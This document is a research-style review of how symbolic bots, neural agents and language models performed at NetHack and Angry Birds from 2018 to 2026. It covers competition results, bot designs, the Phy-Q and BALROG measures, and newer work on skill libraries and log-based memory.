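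No entry ascended, which is how a player wins NetHack, so the median score decided the result. AutoAscend, a symbolic bot by Maciej and Michał Sypetkowski, came first with a median of about 5,300, and symbolic bots also took second and third place. The best neural entry, RAPH, was a hybrid with many hand-written parts. AutoAscend's median was nearly three times RAPH's, which puts RAPH's at around 1,800 or 1,900. The best single game by a symbolic bot scored about five times as much as the best by a neural entry. Neural agents had improved since 2020, to nearly five times the median of that year's baseline.

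Most of these games ended near the surface. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) later tested AutoAscend on 3,402 dungeons, and the deepest level it reached averaged 3.1. RAPH seems to have stayed mostly on the first level. But about one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached level 10, and the organisers' results post on the NetHack Challenge site mentions agents that descended more than 20 levels and scored over 100,000.

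The entries played more than half a million evaluation games between them, and none ended in ascension. The final round allowed AutoAscend up to 12,288 games. If it won one game in 4,096 on average, it would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least once in that many, so its true win rate was probably lower.

The teams behind the two best symbolic bots often had plenty of experience with machine learning. Both told the organisers that they had meant to enter the neural track but found that their symbolic methods scaled better. This is stronger evidence for symbolic methods than the ranking alone, because it rules out the possibility that the best programmers simply preferred them. The organisers also supplied two working neural agents as starting points but no symbolic one, so these teams wrote thousands of lines of code from scratch.

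The competition only compared what fairly small teams could build in under five months. None of the prizewinners who co-wrote the organisers' report worked at DeepMind or OpenAI, which had produced many of the best results on other games. A neural agent with far more training might have done better, though nothing in the results suggests it would have won the game.

### How AutoAscend works

AutoAscend has one part that keeps track of the game and another that chooses what to do. The first part reads the screen and stores information the screen no longer shows: earlier levels, the contents of bags, the age of corpses, and which monsters are peaceful.

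AutoAscend also identifies objects. A player who finds a potion sees only its appearance, such as its colour, and the link between appearance and effect changes from game to game. AutoAscend keeps a list of possible identities for each object and shortens it using clues such as the price in a shop. Within one game, each kind of potion has its own appearance, so once the bot has identified the pink potion as healing, it can rule out healing for every other colour.

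The second part is a collection of *strategies*. Each strategy has a condition for starting and a description of what to do, according to the code's guide, *AutoAscend*. Programmers can combine strategies so that one repeats, runs until something happens, or interrupts another. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main strategies under a central controller, including exploring, fighting and choosing safe food. These share smaller routines, such as one for arranging items.

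In a fight, AutoAscend considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, which makes 32. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that frightens many monsters away. A hand-written formula gives each action a score, and the bot takes the highest. An imaginary fight shows how the strategies take over from one another:

1. A Valkyrie is exploring when a jackal comes into view. This meets the condition for fighting, so the fighting strategy interrupts exploration.
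2. Throwing a dagger gets the highest score. The bot turns this choice into three keystrokes: *t* for throw, a letter for the dagger and another for the direction.
3. More jackals arrive and surround the hero. Retreating to a spot where fewer of them can attack may now score higher than striking.
4. The hero's health becomes dangerously low, so the emergency strategy interrupts the fight. With no healing potion or spell available, the hero prays, which often restores health. Praying too often angers the god, so the bot has to remember when it last prayed.
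5. With the emergency over, the fighting strategy takes control again and kills the last jackal.
6. A fresh jackal corpse is safe to eat, so the hero eats it unless already full, and then goes back to exploring.

The bot doesn't have to discover any of this by chance. An agent that started by pressing the 113 keys at random would throw a particular dagger in a particular direction about once in 113³, or 1.4 million, attempts. It would then have to learn that the throw was a good idea from a few extra points, perhaps much later. Hambro and colleagues blame the neural agents' poor results partly on this difficulty in discovering long, purposeful sequences. They also note that programmers could copy facts about monsters and armour straight into a bot, while nobody had a good way to give a neural agent the same knowledge.

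AutoAscend has rules for far more of the game than it usually reached. For example, it can solve Sokoban, a set of levels where the hero has to push boulders into holes. But when Piterbarg and colleagues examined about 4,300 of its games, they found that it had used every main strategy except the one for Sokoban.

### What the neural entries did

RAPH used a neural network only for fighting. When no monster was near, it went through a list of hand-written skills, such as eating and exploring, and used the first one that applied. When a monster came close enough, the network chose from 19 actions: moving or striking in eight directions, shooting in eight directions, waiting, praying, and writing "Elbereth". Hand-written code gave the network features of the map, the monster and the hero's health instead of the raw screen.

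The team trained the network only on fights, cutting out the play between them and joining the fights together. This removed much of the sparse-reward problem, because a fight is short and a kill earns points immediately. Moving and striking made up 66% of the trained network's actions, shooting 21.6%, waiting 11%, using "Elbereth" 0.3% and praying 0.1%.

Kakao Brain, the runner-up in the neural track, trained its networks on the whole game from scratch. The team replaced key presses with separate choices for the type of action, the direction and the item, so that a key no longer meant different things in different menus. They also trained specialised agents for five difficult roles and gave them extra rewards, such as one for throwing things as a Tourist. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, ten times as many as the 2020 baseline.

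The third-placed team, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, did not use a language model, despite its joke name. Its network learned from a picture of the screen and the game's text, with almost no help specific to NetHack. An early version often got stuck in menus. Among these three entries, those with more human knowledge built in placed higher. This fits the symbolic bots' success, but three entries are too few to establish a pattern.

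### Score and progress

NetHack's in-game score depends partly on monsters killed, levels descended and gold collected. Hambro and colleagues consider it a rough sign of good play. In a sample of 20,000 games won by humans, the average score was 6.98 million, about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, about 2.3 times that median, and some experts deliberately win with as few points as possible. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, and none of them won.

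Some ways of raising the score don't bring a win any closer. Many teams "camped", keeping the hero on the first levels to kill weak monsters. This protects a Tourist or a Healer from early death, but it leaves the hero short of food, and the Amulet is more than 40 levels further down. The NetHack Wiki's *Bot* page describes a more extreme case from a human tournament in 2003, in which a player repeatedly pasted the same list of commands into the game until the score became too large for NetHack to store.

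Ranking bots by median score created another odd incentive. If a bot's Valkyries already score above its overall median, doubling their scores doesn't change the median. The team gains more by helping its weakest characters reach a modest score. Once a game is safely above the median, the agent may as well stop and save computing time, and some agents did. Hambro and colleagues list "quit" as the end of 46% of RAPH's games and 34% of AutoAscend's. An agent that plays on towards the Amulet takes risks that can improve its ranking only if it ascends.

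The choice between median and mean also changes how AutoAscend compares with people. Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Data*, collected about 110,000 of its games and 1.5 million human games from a public server:

| | AutoAscend | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |
| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |
| Median length in turns | 20,414 | 3,766 |

The typical human game is short and low-scoring, but a few very successful games raise the mean. AutoAscend is more consistent but never matches those few games, so it ranks higher by median score (top 7% of players) than by mean (top 15%). Many of those players tried the game only a few times. Among players who had ever scored at least 2,000 points, the usual threshold for no longer being a beginner, AutoAscend ranks in the top 15% by median and the top third by mean.

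Depth alone would not have been a better measure. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues trained four neural agents to raise their score. These agents reached level 3.7 on average, slightly deeper than AutoAscend, but they died within about 1,000 turns, while AutoAscend survived for nearly 20,000. A weak hero can easily descend quickly, but it soon meets monsters it cannot fight. Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions instead count achievements along the way, as one of the human tournaments already does.

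## Angry Birds as the forecast dates passed, 2018 to 2026

At Angry Birds, too, hand-written bots stayed ahead of neural agents, and people stayed ahead of both in every comparison published up to 2025. The forecasters surveyed in 2016 had given a program a 50% chance of beating the best players by 2019 or 2020, and a 90% chance by 2022 or 2026, depending on how the survey asked. The competition's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019), opened their editorial *AI meets Angry Birds* by wondering whether this could be the year that AI surpassed people at the game, though two years earlier 44 of 45 people had beaten every program.

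### The competitions after 2017

Eagle's Wing won in 2017 and again in 2018. The winning program was the same both years, according to *Explore projects*, a list of code repositories from the University of Bamberg. A newer version of Eagle's Wing also competed in 2018 and did worse. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (Nikonova and Gemrot, 2019) gives the quarter-final scores as 405,260 for the 2017 version and 323,050 for the 2018 version.

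BamBirds, a program from the University of Bamberg in Germany, came second. The contest against people was still to come, and the university's *BamBirds Flying High* (2018) calls beating the best human "even tougher" than winning the final. In 2019, BamBirds won in Macao. The International Center for Computational Logic's *Vice World Champion in the AI Birds Challenge!* (2019) reports that a simulation agent from Dresden came second.

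In 2021, BamBirds lost the final to Agent X, a modified version of itself. Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had found a weakness in the published BamBirds code and entered an improved copy, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions*. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023), in *AI Birds*, describe Agent X as a clone of the 2019 program with one parameter changed to make it explore more. Agent X won the final by 257,330 to 168,290. The 2021 BamBirds had beaten it by 312,910 to 270,200 in the round before.

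In both 2018 and 2021, an old program with few or no changes finished ahead of its successor. That would have been less likely if programs had been improving quickly, but a round has only eight levels, so the results don't prove that the successors were worse.

### How BamBirds chooses a shot

BamBirds first won in 2016 and had won three times by the time Wolter and colleagues described it. It is mostly a symbolic bot, with some numbers estimated from recorded games. It chooses a shot as follows:

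1. A vision module outlines and labels the objects in the screenshot, as in the naive agent.
2. The program turns the outlines into relations. Some, such as "above" and "left of", follow from the objects' positions. To find out which objects rest on which, it runs a small physics simulation. In one competition level, its list included `supports(ice0,ice1)`, `protects(struct2,pig1)` and `expl_affects(tnt0,stone7)`, the last of which means that exploding a certain box of TNT would affect a certain stone.
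3. Hand-written rules use the relations to propose shots. According to one rule, an object falls when a bird destroys its support. If an ice block holds up a stone above a pig, the ice therefore becomes a target.
4. Each proposal gets a confidence. A direct shot at an unprotected pig gets the maximum, and a shot that has to bounce off a wall gets little. Formulas fitted to recorded games estimate, for example, how likely a bird is to break through an object.
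5. The program lowers a shot's confidence if a later bird would suit the goal better, and raises it if the current bird is the more useful one.
6. It fires, waits for the blocks to settle and records the points and the pigs destroyed. When it retries a level it has failed, it looks for an alternative to the shots it has already tried.

BamBirds also corrects its aim during play. The game calculates each flight from the slingshot, so an error of more than a few pixels in the slingshot's position can ruin a shot. The scale of the picture matters just as much, because a 2% error would misplace the landing point of a 400-pixel shot by about 8 pixels. The program traces the curve that each bird flew and adjusts its estimates of the slingshot's position and the scale until the predicted curve matches. It does this separately for each level.

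### A bird that has to be wasted

One level that Stephenson and Renz designed to punish greedy programs has a single pig behind two wooden pillars, with stones above them. The player shoots a blue bird first and then a yellow one. The yellow bird can break through both pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one, and the stones then fall and make the level unsolvable. The player has to waste the blue bird, for example by shooting it over the structure, and then win with the yellow one.

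Shooting the blue bird at a pillar kills no pigs with that shot or the next, while wasting it lets the next shot kill one. A program that counts pigs two shots ahead will therefore score wasting the bird higher, but a program that looks only one shot ahead will score both choices zero. If it breaks the tie by counting damage to blocks, it will wrongly choose the pillar. This level needs a first shot that changes nothing, unlike the level that defeated all ten programs in 2017, which needed a first shot that prepared the second.

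BamBirds has no model to predict that the stones will fall. On its first attempt, it may shoot the blue bird at the wood, after which it finds no plan for the yellow bird and loses. On later attempts, it tries other shots. Once it has run out of promising ones, it shoots the blue bird at one of the stones, with little or no effect, and then wins the level with the yellow bird.

The program thus solves the level by elimination, which works if only a few first shots look promising. Finalists typically have 20 minutes for eight levels, enough for about two to five attempts at each, so the program would run out of attempts before trying every shot on a level with ten promising ones. A person who knows what yellow birds do to wood can work out the right shot before firing.

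### The case against simulation and pipelines

Wolter and colleagues ran BamBirds on 131 levels from past competitions, allowing five minutes, or about four attempts, per level. BamBirds failed to solve 32, about a quarter. Five minutes is twice the average time per level in a final, so the program would probably leave more levels unsolved in competition.

Wolter and colleagues argue that a better physics simulation would not help, because small errors in a program's estimates can completely change how a large tower collapses. They cite BamBirds' results against the simulation agent IHSEV in 2016. IHSEV led by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-finals and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-finals, but lost the final by 288,720 to 451,250. The levels became more complex with each round, so they conclude that simulation fails as complexity rises. They mention a similar pattern in 2019.

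The theoretical argument is good, but the competition results are mixed. In the 2017 quarter-finals, the two simulation agents handled unusual levels better than most of the rule-based ones. In the 2018 quarter-finals, IHSEV came second with 398,480 points, ahead of BamBirds with 290,020. Simulation seems unreliable for long collapses but useful for short predictions, and BamBirds itself uses it for short predictions.

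They also criticize the pipeline, in which each step passes its result to the next, from vision to scene analysis to the planner and so on. Each step loses information. When the program turns a picture into "the ice supports the stone", it discards the exact positions and commits to one interpretation. It then has to guess the exact point to aim at to carry out the plan "hit the ice". If the shot fails, the program can't determine whether the plan or the aim was wrong.

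A person can notice that a whole approach isn't working and look at the scene afresh. Wolter and colleagues propose to imitate this with a network of modules that pass information in both directions. Each module would keep a ranked list of alternatives and revise it as the others revised theirs, and the program would act once the top-ranked alternatives stopped changing. The aim correction already works a little like this, because the result of a shot changes how the program interprets the image.

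Engineers have a reason to avoid designs with interacting modules, because changing one module can break the others. Wolter and colleagues respond with the example of Hearsay-II, a 1970s architecture whose modules were as accurate without full synchronisation as with it.

Their own experiment is less convincing. BamBirds normally considers certain risky shots only when it has found no others. When they changed it to consider those shots every time, it failed on 36 of 131 levels instead of 32. They take this as a sign that adjusting the set of options during play helps, but a difference of four levels could easily be chance, and the normal version's rule is very far from a network of interacting modules. They doubted that any program would come close to human performance in the near future.

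### DQ-Birds

The most successful neural agent in the competition was DQ-Birds, by Nikonova and Gemrot. They adapted DeepMind's deep Q-network, originally used for Atari games, to estimate the value of each launch angle from 0 to 90 degrees in one-degree steps. A shot at 49 degrees might earn only a few points while one at 50 degrees cleared the level with a record score, and performance fell sharply when they tried two-degree steps.

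They also used a version of the network that splits its estimate in two:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big).$$

*V*(*s*) is the value of the scene, *A*(*s*, *a*) is how much better or worse shot *a* is than the others, and *n* is the number of possible shots. If rubble has buried the last pig, every shot is about equally useless, so the network can learn one low value for the scene instead of 91 separate ones.

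At first, the agent's reward was +1 for scoring more than 3,000 points and −1 otherwise. The agent averaged about 850,000 points on the first 21 levels of the game, but it received the same reward for 70,000 points as for 3,001. Nikonova and Gemrot therefore changed the reward to the score divided by the best score known for that level. They trained the network on about 115,000 screenshots from the same 21 levels, including about 20,000 from random play.

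The final agent scored 1,007,189 on those levels, with one attempt at each. Four volunteers, who could replay the levels as often as they liked, scored 1,191,660, 1,152,830, 1,019,190 and 983,840. The agent came close to human performance and beat one of the four, but it had practised on these levels. It would probably have beaten two if it had not failed level 18, since it averaged about 50,000 points on the other 20 levels.

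Nikonova and Gemrot's agent could not complete most of the ten levels they had kept out of its training. In the competition, it solved three of eight new levels and came sixth of nine with 185,869 points. The other neural entrant, MYTBirds, solved one. It had trained on more levels, over 100, but in a clone of the game with slightly different physics, and Nikonova and Gemrot suspect that the difference hurt its performance.

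That result dates from 2018, although Wolter and colleagues place it in the 2017 quarter-finals, along with a score of 290,020 for BamBirds. Stephenson and colleagues, who organised the 2017 competition, do not list DQ-Birds among its entrants and give BamBirds 89,830 points in that quarter-final. Nikonova and Gemrot report both 185,869 and 290,020 as results from 2018, and the University of Bamberg's project list also describes the agent as a 2018 participant.

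Neural agents did no better in the following years. *Angry AI Birds*, a December 2022 blog post that appears to quote the competition's website, reports that no agent using deep learning had ever reached the semi-finals and that none of the best agents came close to good human players.

### Phy-Q

A competition score doesn't show which kinds of physical reasoning a program lacks, because one level may require several. Xue, Pinto and colleagues, including the competition's founder, Renz, built a test to separate them, which they describe in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (2021). The test has 15 scenarios, such as rolling an object into a pig, bouncing a bird off a surface, clearing a path, or taking a shot that destroys fewer pigs now to destroy more later. Each scenario has two to eight templates, 75 in all, and the researchers generated 100 tasks from each template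 by moving objects and adding distractions.

A player who understands the rule behind a task should be able to solve it without very precise aim, and both people and programs get help with trajectories. The tasks run in a research clone of Angry Birds at up to 50 times normal speed, so lack of practice is much less of a problem than in the original game.

In one of their two tests of the learning agents, Xue and colleagues trained each agent on 80 tasks from a template and tested it on the other 20. Two agents that received a list of objects and their outlines solved about 33% of the test tasks, and two that received screenshots solved about 24%. BamBirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab, which had never seen the tasks, solved about 15%.

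In the other test, the agents trained on some of a scenario's templates and were tested on others that followed the same rule. The four learning agents now solved between 9% and 14%, fewer than any of the hand-written programs. They had learned to handle particular arrangements of blocks but not, for example, that a bird can reach a pig by bouncing.

The Phy-Q score summarises the second test. It leaves out the first two scenarios, in which the player only has to hit a pig directly, and compares a program's pass rate *P* with the average human rate *H* in each of the other 13:

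$$Z = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{m=3}^{15}\frac{P_m - H_m}{\sigma_m}, \qquad \text{score} = 100 + 100\,\frac{Z}{|Z_{\text{random}}|}.$$

Here σ*ₘ* is the standard deviation of the human rates in scenario *m*. An average person scores 100, and a player that shoots at random scores 0. The table shows the hand-written programs' scores and their pass rates on levels from the 2021 competition.

| Player | Phy-Q score | Pass rate on 2021 competition levels |
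|---|---|---|
| Average person | 100 | – |
| BamBirds | 14 | 27% |
| Eagle's Wing | 12 | 20% |
| Datalab | 7 | 20% |
| Random shots | 0 | – |
| Pig Shooter | −2 | 0% |

One point on this scale equals about 0.07 human standard deviations, so BamBirds was about 6.3 standard deviations below the human average and the random player about 7.4. Pig Shooter solved none of the 2021 levels. It fires at a random pig, like the naive agent that won the first competition in 2012, so the levels had become much harder for programs that ignore the blocks.

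Programs did best where their programmers had written a suitable rule. BamBirds led at clearing paths and at making objects fall on pigs, and it was the only hand-written program tested that had a rule for blocks that protect a pig. Eagle's Wing and Datalab both have rules for round objects, and they led at rolling them.

The volunteers were not experienced players, but they solved almost every task within five attempts. They needed 1.86 attempts per task on average and thought for about 24 seconds. Unlike the learning agents, which got a single attempt at each test task, the volunteers could learn from a failed shot. This advantage could explain a small gap but hardly one of 86 points. More seriously, Xue and colleagues did not test a simulation agent such as IHSEV.

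BamBirds' 27% pass rate may be consistent with Wolter and colleagues' finding that it solved three-quarters of levels. The 27% is an average over single attempts, while Wolter and colleagues counted a level as solved if any of about four attempts succeeded. A program with a 27% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because real levels vary in difficulty and the two sets of levels were different.

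### General-purpose models

All of these programs were built for Angry Birds or trained on it. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, on six physics games and simulations. They gave the models no training on the tasks. For Angry Birds, a model received a screenshot and a list of the available birds, and replied with a line of code that set the shot's angle, from 0 to 90 degrees, and its power, from 0 to 1. It then saw the result and chose its next shot.

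The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 of the 34 levels (41.18%), while non-expert humans cleared 22 (64.71%). Across all the games, Xu and colleagues found that models could often describe the physics of a scene but struggled to turn the description into a precise action.

A lead of eight levels in 34 is much smaller than the gap between people and programs in Phy-Q. Xu and colleagues' results do not show that general models had overtaken BamBirds by 2025, because they used different levels and tested none of the competition programs. The people in their test failed about a third of the levels, while those in Phy-Q failed almost none. The comparison is also out of date, because much stronger models have since replaced every model in it.

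Little has been published about how newer models play Angry Birds. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) tests models on new games adapted from popular ones. In its version of Angry Birds, the model often could not estimate the correct launch angle, and in one example it fired in the wrong direction. People made similar mistakes at first but quickly improved. This describes typical failures rather than a measured success rate, and the adapted game has its own layouts, controls and physics.

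*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (September 2026) tested a model called V-JEPA2 on a related task, answering questions about what would happen next in videos of moving objects. The model was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people. But it disagreed with people on 26.4% of the answers, while people disagreed with each other on only 4.8%. It was better than people at scenes with linked objects, but more than ten percentage points worse at dominoes and at rolling or sliding objects, which are common in Angry Birds. Choosing a shot is also harder than predicting the outcome of a video, because the player has to compare many possible outcomes without seeing any of them.

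### The standing in 2026

According to IJCAI's *Competitions* (2022), the next AIBIRDS contest was scheduled for 27 July 2022. It was to have a standard track and a novelty track, in which the organisers add new objects or change the properties of old ones during play, and programs have to notice and adapt. There appear to be no public results from that event, and no sign of a later competition or of any human challenge after 2021.

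There is fairly good evidence of how programs compared with people at the earlier 90% date, mid-2022. Xue and colleagues and Wolter and colleagues knew the leading programs well, and both groups found them far below human level at about that time. There is almost no evidence for the later date, mid-2026. The last published comparison between people and general models on Angry Birds levels dates from August 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a leading 2026 model with average players on new levels, let alone with the best players.

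The present standing of people and models at Angry Birds has not been measured. People were beating the programs of 2021, but those were mostly the work of students and small academic teams, and the models that have appeared since then are a different kind of player. Strength at other tasks doesn't establish that a model is good at this one, since the failures in AI GameStore are only months old.

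The official version of the test would be awkward to repeat. It runs on an old browser edition of Rovio's game, and according to the setup notes for BamBirds, legal constraints prevent the team from publishing parts of the game server. But Phy-Q's clone and tasks are public, so a laboratory could test a current model on them and compare it with the recorded human results. Those results leave out the best players, so to test the milestone as the survey worded it, someone would have to give expert players and the program the same new levels.

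## NetHack, 2022 to 2026

Unlike Angry Birds, NetHack has been used in several tests of recent models, and one of those models won the game in September 2026. After hand-written bots beat neural agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, researchers first tried to close the gap by training networks to copy the best of the bots. Later they turned to language models, which had already learned a good deal about NetHack from their training text, but it was hard to turn that knowledge into tens of thousands of sensible moves.

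### Copying AutoAscend

AutoAscend, the bot that won in 2021, was a convenient source of training data because it could play as many games as researchers wanted to record. Hambro and colleagues had published about 110,000 of its games, with every screen and keystroke. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg and colleagues changed AutoAscend's code to also record which of its strategies was in control at each step, and they collected about three billion steps in this form.

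A network that learns by imitation practises predicting the teacher's next keystroke. If *hₜ* is everything the network has seen up to step *t*, and *aₜ* is the key that AutoAscend pressed, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

which is small when the network gave that key a high probability. The trouble is that a keystroke on its own says little about its purpose. A step east may be part of exploring a corridor, chasing a wounded jackal or backing away from a healthy one, and the right next key is different in each case. If the recordings include the strategy *gₜ*, the network can learn to predict the strategy first and then the key that goes with it. Training then lowers

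$$-\log \pi(g_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g_t).$$

Adding this hierarchy helped, as did using a larger network that included a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The best agent trained by imitation alone had a median score 127% higher than that of earlier neural agents trained on recordings. Piterbarg and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to let agents practise in the game after imitation. The best of these agents beat the previous neural record for that kind of training by 25%.

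Scores grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of recorded games used for training, so going from 100,000 games to a million could be expected to add no more points than going from 10,000 to 100,000 had. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not bring neural agents up to the level of AutoAscend, let alone the best human players.

The length of AutoAscend's games suggests why copying it is hard. Its median game lasts 20,414 turns, so a network that departs from it in one turn out of a hundred will do so about 200 times, and a single mistake in NetHack can be fatal. A departure that doesn't kill the hero may still lead to a situation that AutoAscend would have avoided, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Even a perfect copy would only have been as good as AutoAscend, which never won.

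The same three researchers then tried a small language model in *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). They described the game to it in text and, after the first screen, listed only what had changed since the previous one. The model matched the best neural agents with about 1,800 times fewer training examples, but AutoAscend still outperformed every other agent. According to *Syllabus* (2024), NetHack was still one of the hardest tests for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by practice. Those agents trailed both hand-written bots and networks trained by imitation.

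### Measuring progress without a win

An agent that always dies early needs some measure other than winning, and the 2021 competition had shown that the game's own score is a poor one. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models assembled by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, uses records of human games instead. It takes two numbers from each game: the deepest dungeon level the hero reached, *d\**, and the highest experience level, *x\**, which rises as the hero kills monsters. The progression score is

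$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_{\text{depth}}(d^*),\; p_{\text{experience}}(x^*)\big),$$

where each *p* estimates how often people who got that far went on to win. A hero on the first level with no experience scores 0%, and an ascension scores 100%.

These percentages are low for most of the game because most people lose too. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* reports that only about 0.96% of the games played on a popular public server in January 2024 ended in ascension. A score of 5% therefore means that a game has started much better than the average human game, not that the hero is a twentieth of the way through the dungeon.

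It also doesn't mean that the program would win one game in twenty from there. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually collected armour and experience on the way, while a program may simply have run down every staircase it found. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people who reach dungeon level 10 go on to win, and 1% of those who reach experience level 3. A hero who falls through trapdoors to dungeon level 10 at experience level 3 gets the higher figure, 10%, but will probably die within a few turns. The measure is harder to inflate than the game's score, but it still overstates how well reckless players are doing.

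### Skills instead of keystrokes

A language model that plays by pressing keys has to generate a response for each step down a corridor. This is slow and expensive, and the model can lose track of what it was doing at any of thousands of steps. Many actions also require several keys in the right order.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from the keys. They wrote CodeHack, a library of 78 skills for NetHack. Each is a Python procedure with a name such as `explore`, `fight_melee` or `emergency_escape`. One decision goes like this:

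1. The model receives its recent actions, the two latest observations and a short description of each skill. An observation includes a text description, a map and the hero's inventory.
2. It answers with the name of one skill, for example `goto_room`.
3. The procedure presses the keys. After each one, it updates its own record of the map, including doors, traps and places the hero has visited.
4. It stops when the hero reaches the room or the way is blocked. It also stops if the hero loses health or a hostile monster comes within reach.
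5. The model chooses again. If the skill did nothing at all, a message tells it so.

This design is close to AutoAscend's, which also has hand-written procedures that can interrupt one another. The main difference is that a language model chooses between the procedures here, while AutoAscend follows rules its programmers wrote.

Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models. Each model played with keystrokes only, with skills only and with both, while the observations and the map-tracking code stayed the same. The hero was always a human Valkyrie. Each model played 64 games with each set of actions, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the cost. No game could last more than 5,000 steps.

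| | Keystrokes only | Skills only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: average progression | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| GPT-5: average deepest level | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5: average game score | 233 | 1,279 |
| GPT-5: games that reached level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| GPT-5: cost per game | $50.41 | $6.44 |
| All 14 models: average progression | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| All 14 models: average cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 |

With keystrokes, GPT-5 cost about $50 a game and on average got no further than the first or second level. Both columns show the same model with the same knowledge of NetHack, so most of its weakness with keystrokes was in carrying out plans. Smaller tests on custom-built levels support this. On a level where the hero has to find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur, GPT-5 succeeded 28% of the time with keystrokes and 97% with skills. On the hardest level, which combines a maze, a river of lava and a minotaur,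 it never succeeded with keystrokes and still failed three times in four with skills.

A fixed library of skills can't cover everything in a game as odd as NetHack. In one game where GPT-5 had both skills and keystrokes, its hero was in a vault, a sealed room full of gold, when a guard ordered it to drop the gold. The library had no skill for that, so GPT-5 could obey only by using keystrokes. It first opened and cancelled some unrelated menus, called `explore` to no effect, and walked north and back. Eventually it dropped all 650 gold pieces with keystrokes, followed the corridor out and went back to using `explore`.

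On average, agents with both skills and keystrokes made 95% as much progress as agents with skills alone, but cost 2.3 times as much. Choosing between a skill and a key is an extra burden, and GPT-5 sometimes pressed keys aimlessly. But when Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills, the progress of Gemma-4-31B, one of the 14 models, generally fell less if it could fall back on keystrokes. Losing the exploration skills, which included using stairs, hurt it badly either way.

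They also trained two small models on the game. Qwen-3.5-4B averaged 1.49% with skills and no training. After imitating 1,024 games played by Gemma-4-31B and then training with reinforcement learning, it averaged 5.25%, more than the much larger GPT-5 had managed without any training on NetHack. It reached only 1.94% when the reinforcement learning used keystrokes instead of skills. This is again a problem of exploration, because a beginner will quite often find the stairs by choosing skills at random but will mostly bump into walls by choosing keys at random.

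None of this was close to winning, as Cupiał and colleagues acknowledge. The limit of 5,000 steps practically ruled out a win, so the test measured how well models play the opening. With skills, GPT-5 went deeper on average than AutoAscend, whose deepest level averaged 3.1 in Piterbarg and colleagues' test, but it scored about a quarter of AutoAscend's median. Some of that gap is due to the step limit, since AutoAscend's games usually last about four times as long. The rest is probably because GPT-5 took its hero downstairs too early, as the neural agents of 2020 had done.

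Cupiał and colleagues thought progress would come from models that write their own skills, notice when one keeps failing and repair it. They also suggested that models write tools for looking up what they had seen earlier in the game.

### Memory kept as a log

Looking things up matters because a winning game is too long for a language model to keep in its *context*, the text it works from when it produces an answer. The standard agent in *BALROG* receives only its last 16 observations. Longer contexts exist, but they are expensive, and models tend to use them less well as they fill up.

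The usual remedy is to save summaries or notes, but the agent must then decide in advance what will matter. Suppose it sees a pink potion for sale in a shop on level 2 and leaves the potion out of its summary because it seems unimportant. Eight thousand moves later, the agent is badly wounded and finds another pink potion. The shop's price would have helped to identify it, but the agent has no record of that price.

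Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, avoided this choice by saving everything. Their method, published in July 2026, has two parts:

- **Writing.** After every action, the harness adds an entry to a text file. The entry contains the action's number, the agent's plan in brief, the action itself and the screen that resulted. Nothing is shortened or thrown away.
- **Reading.** The agent searches the file with ordinary programming tools. It can find every line that mentions "pink potion", or write a short Python program to answer a more complicated question.

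Such a file soon becomes far too long for any model to read through, but a model can search even a log of more than 100,000 lines in a moment. The method relies on search, which models had recently become very good at because programmers use them to search large codebases.

For the NetHack tests, Fox and colleagues ran GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The agent could submit up to 30 actions at a time and up to 20,000 per game. It played "lifetimes" of five games and kept its log from one game to the next. The comparison agent had the same model and tools and could write its own notes, but had no automatic log.

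With the log, the agent scored up to 2.2 times as high as the comparison agent. The benefit grew over a lifetime, which is consistent with the agent learning from its earlier deaths. The best game reached 25.7% progression in a single run and 40.8% within a lifetime, while the best previously published game had reached 20.6%.

These figures are much higher than GPT-5's 4.64%, but they are the best results from several games, while GPT-5's is an average over 32. The agents could also take four times as many actions. In addition, the 40.8% came from a lifetime of five games that all used the same *seed*, the number from which the game generates its random choices. If the agent learned in the first game that pink potions heal, it could use that in the second. An ordinary player who dies gets a new dungeon, where pink potions may do something else. The single-run figure is therefore the better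 guide to how well the agent could play ordinary NetHack.

Fox and colleagues also compared their results with Glyphbox, a NetHack-specific harness written by a hobbyist who had never won the game. Glyphbox could find paths and explore automatically, and it kept explicit notes.

### The first ascension by a language model

Kenny, who writes the blog Vaguely Aligned, had played NetHack on and off for years without an ascension and began to wonder whether a language model could manage one. In a January 2026 post, Kenny described building a harness and watching various models struggle in it, and ended by asking whether a model's first win would come before Kenny's own.

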